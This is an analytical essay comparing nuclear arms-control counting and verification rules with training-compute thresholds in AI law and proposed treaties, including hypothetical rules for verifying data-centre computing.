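Russia's 1,537 warheads included one for each of its 76 bombers. The other 1,461 were on 445 missiles, about 3.3 on each. Pifer had reported that most analysts put the real number of deployed Russian warheads at 2,600 to 2,700, and the bomber rule probably explains most of the difference. If each bomber had counted as 16 warheads, the most cruise missiles that START I allowed on a Soviet bomber, the Russian total would have been 2,677. Many of the bombers could not carry 16, so the close match is partly luck.

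### Fifty silos in Montana

Taking the missile out of a silo reduced the warhead count at once, but the empty silo still counted toward the limit of 800. The negotiators added this limit so that neither side could keep a large reserve of empty launchers and fill them quickly. To stop a silo from counting, the owner generally had to destroy it.

In 2008, the Air Force removed the Minuteman III missiles from 50 silos at Malmstrom Air Force Base, but the empty silos stayed in the launcher count until the Air Force eliminated them in 2014. These silos had held the base's only MIRVed missiles when Soviet negotiators brought up Malmstrom during the SALT II talks. New START required the owner to eliminate a silo by removing its door and then blowing up the top, digging it out or filling it in. At Malmstrom, crews filled the silos with earth and gravel. Russia could check the result by satellite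 and send inspectors to the site.

The United States kept another 50 silos empty but in working order. They counted toward the 800 but not toward the 700 or the 1,550.

Converting launchers caused more argument than destroying them, because a silo filled with gravel was clearly unusable. In 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had disabled 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers that it no longer counted under the treaty. The United States said the conversions met the treaty's terms.

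### From pandemic to expiry

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He complained that the Americans were trying to get into Russia's nuclear sites while also wanting to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. The United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and telemetry. Both governments said they would keep to the limits.

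By then Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so adding two more would have been a violation. In January 2025 the State Department reported "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits, but thought it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times during 2024.

The two countries had already used the treaty's only extension, which ran to 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump ignored the offer, according to the Los Angeles Times, and said he wanted a new treaty that included China. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

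Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports the American case for letting the treaty lapse. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward". He also pointed to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. China's growth is a good reason to want a wider treaty but a weaker one for turning down another year of limits on Russia, unless Washington wanted to start adding warheads itself.

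The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need for talks as soon as possible. In May, Trump said that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had responded positively to the idea of capping American, Russian and Chinese warheads (Associated Press, *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*, 2026). But in August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Washington and Moscow were not holding talks, and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

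Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that their statement gave no timetable and did not mention an agreement to reduce weapons.

### Could satellites replace the inspectors?

In a report written for the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda proposed keeping the treaty's limits and resuming its data exchanges, but replacing inspectors with "cooperative technical means", in which each side deliberately shows its forces to the other's satellites. Each side would open silo doors and submarine hatches at times the other chose, paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers, and give notice before loading missiles. It might also uncover the reentry vehicles on a chosen missile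 so that a satellite could count them.

The proposal is most convincing for launchers. In 2021 private analysts using commercial satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Loading a missile is also hard to hide. A study from 2000 estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 took about 12 hours, and the vehicles involved show up even in fairly coarse images.

Commercial satellites are less useful for details. The small fins that mark nuclear-armed B-52s are about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel in a typical high-resolution commercial image. A large painted code would be easier to read. In one commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or only the seals that keep water out.

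Government satellites are sharper. A photograph that Trump posted in 2019 revealed that American ones could resolve 10 centimetres or better. A reentry vehicle about half a metre wide would be five pixels across at that resolution, but less than two in a 30-centimetre image. So the United States seems able to count reentry vehicles from orbit, at least in good weather. It is less clear whether Russia could do it equally well, and it would be hard to persuade either country to accept an agreement that only the other could check.

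The bigger problem is that a satellite on a predictable orbit sees a silo only briefly, while New START inspectors could watch it continuously from the moment its door opened. Morić and Korda answer that the inspecting side would choose the missile and the time, and would give too little notice for the owner to change the load. That could work for silos, where removing reentry vehicles takes time and equipment. It would be harder for mobile missiles, which travel in sealed canisters, and for American submarines, because crews load their missiles under a roof.

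The one advantage of remote checks would be that they could be more frequent. If one missile in ten was overloaded, as in the START I example, forty random checks a year instead of ten would cut the chance of finding no overloaded missiles from 35 per cent to about 1.5 per cent (0.9⁴⁰), provided each check was as reliable as an inspector's count.

Morić and Korda are inconsistent about how reliable the checks would be. They say in one place that, with full cooperation, satellites could provide as much transparency as New START did, and in another that detection would at first be less likely than with inspectors. The second claim is more believable. The purpose of an inspection was to compare the inspector's count with a declared number, though they write at one point that the inspector had no such number. Remote counting would need the same declarations to be of much use.

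They point out that inspections rarely found violations, and that Washington could still rule out large-scale cheating two years after Russia suspended the treaty. But inspections may have found few violations because they deterred cheating. The American assessment also drew on other intelligence and on what inspectors had learned over the previous decade.

Another suggestion is to assign a fixed number of warheads to each missile type, as START I did. This would make the total easy to calculate, but if nobody could look at the reentry vehicles, even from orbit, a side could declare three warheads per missile and load six.

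Without such cooperation, satellites can still count silos, bombers and most submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. They also cannot reliably distinguish a visit for maintenance from a visit to add warheads. Putting two more warheads on each of 400 Minuteman IIIs would add 800 to the American force and require about 400 silo visits. Analysts would probably notice if crews made all the visits in a few months, but not if they spread them over several years of routine maintenance. Pifer estimated in 2010 that the United States, once it had met New START's limits, could go from 1,550 deployed warheads to more than 3,000 within months.

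The inspectors' findings are also becoming less useful as both countries replace their missiles. Russia had not yet put its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, into service when inspections stopped, so no American inspector has counted the reentry vehicles on one.

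## Computing thresholds in AI law and treaty proposals

Lawmakers have already written counting rules for AI. Most count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a developer uses to train a model, as a proxy for what the model can do.

### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The Act does not forbid models above this threshold, but the developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders.

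Developers do the counting themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any reasonably accurate method and describe two. One works from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* a chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed the developer achieves. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

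The other method works from the model:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

*P* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues explain that running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. They apply the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

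The Commission's general rule is that the total includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the total includes the computation used to write all 100, unless the examples are publicly accessible. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count, and neither does training an auxiliary model that only scores the main model's answers.

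The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The student's total leaves out the computation used to train the parent. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore gain much of the ability of a parent trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still fall below the threshold. The parent would exceed the threshold, but the Act might not cover it if the developer never sold it, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Carter had a similar worry about MIRVs being moved from one missile to another.

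One defence of this exclusion is that a developer who distils someone else's model may not know how much computation went into it. But Erben and colleagues warn that every such definition gives developers a reason to design training so that it technically complies.

The guidelines also allow an error of 30 per cent either way, provided the figure is the developer's best judgement. A training run reported at 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 10²⁵. This allowance seems reasonable for an estimate made before training has finished, and it matters much less than the choice of what to count.

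### Contesting the count

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing before the main training run begins. START I similarly counted silos before they held missiles.

The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a developer argue, when it notifies the Commission of a model, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The developer's best argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, which it can support with actual or forecast test results. The developer bears the burden of proof, as did the owner of a bomber that SALT II would otherwise have counted. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again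 when the relevant facts change substantially.

The Commission will not exempt a powerful model from the extra duties on the argument that safeguards make it safe. It considers safeguards part of how a developer meets those duties. SALT II's type rule likewise allowed no exceptions based on evidence about a particular silo.

Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model that the threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria it must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, and later including test results and the number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. SALT II had no such remedy for a missile that one side suspected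 of carrying MIRVs.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and keep fines and demands for access to a model in reserve. This arrangement is a little like the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva, except that the European Commission can punish the AI providers it is talking to.

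### California's law and MIRI's proposed ban

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. It applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have begun to. The total includes the computing used for later fine-tuning and other major changes. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

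Revenue is a second proxy, meant to spare small companies. It is easier to audit than training compute but even less informative about a model. SB 53 doesn't require developers to file their compute totals with anyone, so an outsider can check whether a company published its framework but can't tell whether a company that published nothing was required to. Changing the threshold takes new legislation, though from 2027 a state department must recommend updates each year.

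The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, wants a much stricter rule. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be allowed only if monitored. Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move into facilities that the parties could monitor.

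The chip limit helps enforce the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need five years to reach that total. The same cluster would need only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training is supposed to begin, so enforcing this lower limit would depend partly on honest declarations.

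| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | Training compute | Training compute, plus revenue for the heaviest duties | Training compute and AI chips |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²² FLOP for monitoring, 10²⁴ for a ban; 16 H100s or the equivalent |
| Who reports | The developer, to the Commission | The developer, to the public and the state, but without a compute total | Developers and governments, to an international body |
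| What an outsider could check | The Commission can demand records and access to the model; others see a public list of models | Whether the required documents exist | Declared chips and the facilities that hold them |

### What an outsider could check

Erben and colleagues split verification into two problems: checking the totals that developers declare and finding undeclared training runs. For declared totals, a regulator can compare the results of the two formulas. If the chips and running time imply 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP but the parameters and data imply 10²⁵, something in the declaration is wrong or missing. The guidelines let developers choose one method, but Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both.

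The hardware figures are easier for an outsider to confirm. A company that rents out computing power knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and much of this is less sensitive than the parameters and training data, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. Even when some of the inputs are guesses, the two methods generally agree to within a factor of two, according to earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite. But that is too coarse near a threshold, because an outsider could estimate that a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP used anywhere from half to twice the limit. The dispute over the SS-25 started in much the same way, with a rule that required more precision than the measurements had.

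Undeclared training runs are harder to check. Regulators could keep a register of large clusters, require computing companies to identify their biggest customers, and protect whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is possible without new legal powers or international agreements.

They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This is easy, because anyone can run the tests. But unlike an extra reentry vehicle found under a cover, unusually good performance can have an innocent explanation. The developer may have a better training method, which the tests could not distinguish from under-reporting. If methods improve sixfold in a year, an honest developer a year ahead of its rivals would appear to have hidden five-sixths of its compute.

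### Does more computation still mean more capability?

The case for the proxy starts from scaling laws, which are patterns in how a model's performance improves with more computation, parameters and data in training. For several years, the most capable models were mostly those trained with the most computation. Nearly all of that computation went into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

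Training compute is now less closely tied to capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was generally more capable. OpenAI seems to have got better returns by starting from a smaller model and doing more post-training, in which the model learns from its attempts at difficult problems. A threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

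Both the EU and California count post-training, so the fall in total computation did not come from a gap in their definitions. Epoch expected the fall to be temporary because developers would eventually scale up post-training too. One reversal doesn't end the trend, but it does show that a developer can release a better model with less total computation by using it more effectively.

Training thresholds also miss computation spent after training. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have improved answers by letting models reason at length before replying, and users can run a model many times and keep the best result. Neither changes the training total, so a model counts the same whether it runs with little computation or a lot, even though its performance can differ greatly. START I similarly counted a given B-52 the same whatever it was carrying that day. Regulators can't easily extend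 a training threshold to cover this computation, because they would have to track how thousands of customers use the model.

Outsiders are also losing the data they need to test the proxy. Erben and colleagues note that developers seldom report training compute, and that China's DeepSeek was the only company making reasoning models that had given details of its training. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 keep the parameters private, and no good public estimates of those models' training compute exist. The Commission may have received totals in confidence, but independent researchers cannot use those to check whether 10²⁵ still separates the most capable models from the rest.

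### Two years of drift

Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take, after *t* years,

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{25}}{r^{t}}$$

The answer depends heavily on *r*, which nobody knows very well. A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues works out at about 3 times a year for language models. In December 2025 Epoch put the rate at about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. MIRI estimates 16 to 60, but for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly later developers can match what a leading model has already done.

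| Reduction each year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

At the bottom of Epoch's range, a factor of 1, the requirement would not fall. If it fell 60-fold a year, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could finish the training in about five days.

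The higher figures are probably too high for this purpose. Catch-up developers can distil leading models or train on their outputs, so part of the computation they save was done by somebody else. They can also tune a small model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at everything else. And compounding any of these rates for two years assumes steady progress, whereas Erben and colleagues think breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. But a regulator who wants to know when a dangerous capability will take little computation to develop should care most about catch-up progress, including the part that comes from distillation. A planning range of 3 to 16 times a year, which is fast even at the low end, seems defensible.

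Launcher counts also became a less accurate proxy for warheads, but far more slowly. Between 1972 and 1980, American strategic warheads grew by about 6 per cent a year and Soviet ones by about 12 per cent. The negotiators of SALT II had seven years to respond to MIRVs. At sixfold annual progress, a computing threshold would lose more accuracy as a proxy in one year than the launcher count lost in that period.

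### Up or down?

Nearly everyone who wants to change the European threshold wants to raise it, although this drift seems to be a reason to lower it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶, because the current threshold would also cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which suggests that the regulator's workload is hard to plan.

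The disagreement is over the threshold's purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a moving standard. On that reading, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, which Erben and colleagues say have grown four- to fivefold a year. After two years, it would be between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas a threshold meant to correspond to a fixed level of capability would fall to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP at Epoch's central rate. The two differ by a factor of roughly 600 to 900.

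The moving standard fits the text of the Act better, but it is an odd way to define risk. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become harmless because a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts, and that newer models may help defend against older ones. This is plausible for some dangers, such as attacks on software that defenders can repair, but much less plausible for others.

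The experts' recommendation also assumes that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, an assumption that has held up poorly. They acknowledged that the measurements were very uncertain and warned that the threshold might have to come down if the trend reversed. Epoch's central estimate of efficiency growth is sixfold, above the experts' four- to fivefold figure for compute. The experts also saw no sign that developers were getting large gains from cheap post-training on existing models, but they did their work before OpenAI released GPT-5, which comes close to fitting that description.

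The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires the Commission to make such changes "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and governments had urged an update, that tens more models were about to cross the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to anything. The text as of 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

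Erben and colleagues considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but companies could move it by choosing when to disclose a run. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by an expert body, with formal reviews twice a year. No arms control treaty revised its main limits nearly that often, though none had a single regulator that could change them without the other side's consent.

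### The case for a first filter

The best argument for using training compute is that a regulator can apply it before a model exists. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and by then the developer may already be using it internally or someone may have stolen it. Training compute is known roughly in advance, and because it is expensive, it points to the few companies that can best afford to be regulated. Erben and colleagues argue that every alternative does worse on these counts. They would use training compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer study, but they don't think it can track a particular level of capability over time.

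A compute threshold that selects models for further scrutiny can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a hard limit. The European Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, and calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One of its examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that exceeds the lower figure but is not general-purpose because it only transcribes speech. If a model is wrongly included above 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer has to do some paperwork and evaluation but can contest the result.

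Models that the threshold wrongly excludes are the bigger worry. Designation is supposed to catch them, but the Commission can only designate models it knows about. It should learn about a popular product that outsiders can test, but it is less likely to learn about a model that a company uses only internally, or a small one that someone tuned for a dangerous task and shared privately. It makes more sense to look for such models in other ways and reserve the threshold for the largest training runs, because a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover a great many harmless models.

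This defence does not carry over to MIRI's draft, where crossing 10²⁴ FLOP would itself be the violation. If better methods let developers reach the same capabilities below the limit, the limit fails at its main purpose, however well inspectors count chips. MIRI anticipated this, and the draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. If such a ban worked, it would slow the drift directly, which the European and Californian rules do not attempt. But a few people with modest equipment can do this research, and the parties would find it much harder to observe than to count chips. The effectiveness of the draft's compute limit would therefore depend on research restrictions that are hard to verify.

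## Writing counting rules for AI computing

Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without the other's consent. One of them has a data centre with 100,000 identical AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. That size is realistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts frontier development in early 2025 at close to hundreds of thousands of chips.

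### A number for each type of chip

START I counted each missile of a given type as carrying an agreed number of warheads. The hypothetical agreement could likewise count each chip of a given type as performing an agreed number of operations per second, most obviously its peak speed. Peak speed is easier to establish than a missile's load because the other side can usually buy a chip and time it. If a country makes a chip only for its own use, the agreement would have to require that country to hand over samples.

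Peak speed depends on the format of the numbers, since most AI chips work faster on shorter, less precise ones. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore also rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the number of bits in each number. For an H100, at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, this gives

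$$\text{TPP} = 989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$$

A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score in either format. For the total computation in a training run, the draft takes the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the equivalent is proportional to the number of bits, 10²⁴ operations on 32-bit numbers would count as 2 × 10²⁴, but the same number of 8-bit operations would still count as 10²⁴.

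The hypothetical agreement would treat every installed chip as in use, as START treated every silo as full. Chips that were switched off or waiting for repair would still count until the owner moved them to another declared site or destroyed them in front of inspectors.

The agreement also has to define a site, or an owner could split one data centre into several small ones on paper. MIRI's draft treats chips as a single cluster if they share a location, have links between them faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed its limit of 16 just by being in the same building.

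### Twelve days or twenty-nine

No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the data centre achieves 40 per cent of its peak, which is an assumption and not a measurement. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total would be

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

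| | At 40 per cent of peak | At full peak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total in 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 12 days |
| Number of chips that would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 13,000 |
| Share of the site's chip time over 90 days needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | 13% |

Attributing full peak speed to the site would overstate its computing by a factor of 2.5. START's negotiators could safely count the Minuteman III at its actual warhead load rather than its tested maximum because inspectors were allowed to look under the nose cone.

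Data centres have no equivalent of that inspection yet. Baker and colleagues describe estimating a cluster's best achievable utilisation, and the power it would draw, as unsolved research problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares ways to meter work inside the chip. The cheapest is to use the performance counters that chips already have, but manufacturers designed these for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A separate processor in a tamper-proof case could monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip, but nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

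A 40 per cent rule would also go out of date without any change to the hardware. If better software raised utilisation to 50 per cent, the site would perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and reach the limit in 23 days, but the treaty count would stay the same.

Still, the peak figure would be a poor basis for an accusation, because it would put the site at the limit after 12 days, when an honest developer might have done only 40 per cent of that computation. It seems best to use peak speed to decide which sites need monitoring and how fast inspectors must be able to respond, and to use measured computation to decide whether a country has broken the agreement. The owner of an overcounted site then has to put up with a meter, which is a much smaller burden than being accused of a violation.

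The last row of the table matters for compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how an owner would keep a register of what its chips did, let a verifier check the entries, and show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. The imaginary site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 28 million of them, so the owner would have to account for 87 per cent of the site's chip-hours. At 40 per cent of full speed, the run needs more chip-hours, so the owner would have to account for only 68 per cent.

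Even these shares may be too lenient, because someone could cheat by combining leftover time at a declared site with a few hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each kind of violation. On the peak figure, the owner would then have to account for 94 per cent.

Computation also accumulates over time, whereas a silo that counts as ten warheads still counts as ten a year later. With half as many chips, a developer can reach the same total by training for twice as long. The limit would therefore have to apply to all the computation used in a training run, from start to finish and across every site. A quarterly allowance for each data centre would be simpler, but a developer could stay within it by spreading one run over several quarters.

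### A FROD for a site that only runs models

A data centre's owner might say that it only runs finished models for customers (inference) and so shouldn't count toward a limit on training. Under SALT II, a bomber's owner could support this kind of claim with a functionally related observable difference (FROD).

The closest proposal for data centres is Scher and Thiergart's limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips. Large training runs usually divide the data among many groups, or "pods". After each step, the pods must share the adjustments each would make to the model's parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on pods of 128 H100s, that means sending about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. This is 1.5 million times the bandwidth needed by a pod that only runs the model, which exchanges text with the outside world at about 85 kilobytes a second on generous assumptions.

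Developers can narrow this gap by compressing what the pods share and letting each pod train longer between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 100-fold reduction from each, which lowers the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. That is enough for text, but an exchange of parameters that should take about ten minutes would take 18 hours. They present the limit as an illustration and say a real one would need much more work.

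The imaginary data centre would become 781 isolated pods. A pod running at 40 per cent of peak would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴, the threshold at which MIRI's draft bans training. A site wired this way could therefore pass under a treaty that set the limit at 10²⁶ but fail under MIRI's draft.

A bandwidth limit directly prevents large training runs because they need fast links, whereas the strakelets on a B-52 had nothing to do with carrying missiles. The limit is less effective if developers spend most of their computation having a model write practice answers or synthetic data, because the isolated pods can do that work at full speed and send the text to a smaller training cluster elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this problem. It looks more serious now that developers rely more on post-training.

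The idea fails SALT II's original test of visibility because satellites cannot measure a cable's speed. Inspectors would have to visit, install cameras and check for hidden radio links. A connection as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for some distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. But the inspectors would not need to see the model, the data or the code, which is similar to counting reentry vehicles under a cover.

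The proposal's weakest point is how easily a government could reverse the limits. At 1 megabit a second, loading Llama onto a pod would take about 75 days, so the proposal includes a switch that restores full speed for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could turn on all 781 switches in an afternoon, compared with the 12 days needed to convert a single B-1. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this flexibility, since the parties might later decide that large training runs are safe, but they admit that it makes the agreement easy to break.

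A chip that could only run models would be much harder to convert to training, like an airplane built without a bomb bay would be to convert to a bomber. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies that need early development, but introducing them would not address the millions of general-purpose chips already in use.

A power meter could provide a different kind of evidence. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls fairly regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a site used mainly for either training or inference, and tried to tell which from a meter outside the owner's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm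 rate of 1 per cent.

Those results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real facility of this kind. Other work with a similar power pattern can also trigger false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about three a day at a single site, so inspectors would need to combine many readings before acting. A meter also falls short of a FROD, which is supposed to show what the chips cannot do, because it shows only what they are doing now. It would still be useful alongside slow links, because it might detect training soon after someone restored the fast ones.

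### Conversion, research and revision

The rules in the third column below are illustrations for the imaginary agreement.

| Subject | Treaty precedent | Illustrative rule | Related research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a site to inference only | The B-1, whose missile equipment had to stay away from its bases | Chips count in full until inspectors have checked every pod; the site keeps fast networking equipment for only ten pods | Slow links with a switch that inspectors can check (Scher and Thiergart) |
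| Converting it back | START I's notifications | The owner gives 60 days' notice, and the chips count again from that day | Inspections and cameras to detect changes (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Research | SALT II's exemption for test launchers | Each country may exempt one site with up to 1,000 chips | No monitoring for clusters of up to 16 H100s (MIRI's draft) |
| Revision | START I's limits, which fell in stages | The training limit falls to a third each year unless both countries agree to keep it | A technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes (MIRI's draft) |

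The limit on networking equipment is modelled on START's limits on loading equipment at silo bases. The site needs some fast equipment to load new models, but it can load a few pods at a time. If the owner secretly used all ten sets to join pods for training, the resulting 1,280 chips would need about six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak performance.

To cheat faster, the owner would have to bring in more equipment. Inspectors would then have to notice it within about 12 days, the time the whole site would need to reach the limit at full speed. Visits every three months would be too infrequent, so this rule needs cameras or inspectors on site all the time. The main purpose of the 60 days' notice is to make an undeclared change a violation in itself, which inspectors could report without proving that anyone had trained a model.

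Exempting each small research run would be a mistake. If runs below 10²³ FLOP didn't count, the imaginary data centre could finish one every 42 minutes, or about 3,100 in 90 days, without using any of its allowance, and each run might build on the one before. An exemption for a whole site is easier to check. A site with a thousand chips running at full speed would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

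This still doesn't settle how to count a run that starts from an existing model. MIRI's draft sets a stricter limit for these runs, 10²³ FLOP, and applies it to all further training of models that predate the agreement. The imaginary agreement could instead add the original model's computation to the new model's, including when a developer trains the new model on the original's answers. That would close the gap the EU left for distillation, but inspectors would have to establish where a model came from, and its owner could claim to have started from scratch.

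Revising the limit is awkward because better training methods keep lowering the computation needed for a given capability. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would initially make up the council, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. The veto protects both countries from surprises but lets either block a tighter limit when it has the most to gain from the old one. Making the reduction automatic, as in the illustrative rule, puts the burden of acting on whoever wants to keep the current limit.

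The automatic reduction would give inspectors more sites to watch and less time to respond. After two years the limit would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The imaginary data centre could reach that in about three days at 40 per cent of peak, and a site with only 3,600 chips could reach it in 90 days.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep this up indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. On this view, the limit could rise with the largest training runs, and an agreement would give governments more time. They mention restrictions on chip production and large experiments as a costly way to gain further time.

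### Where models differ from missiles

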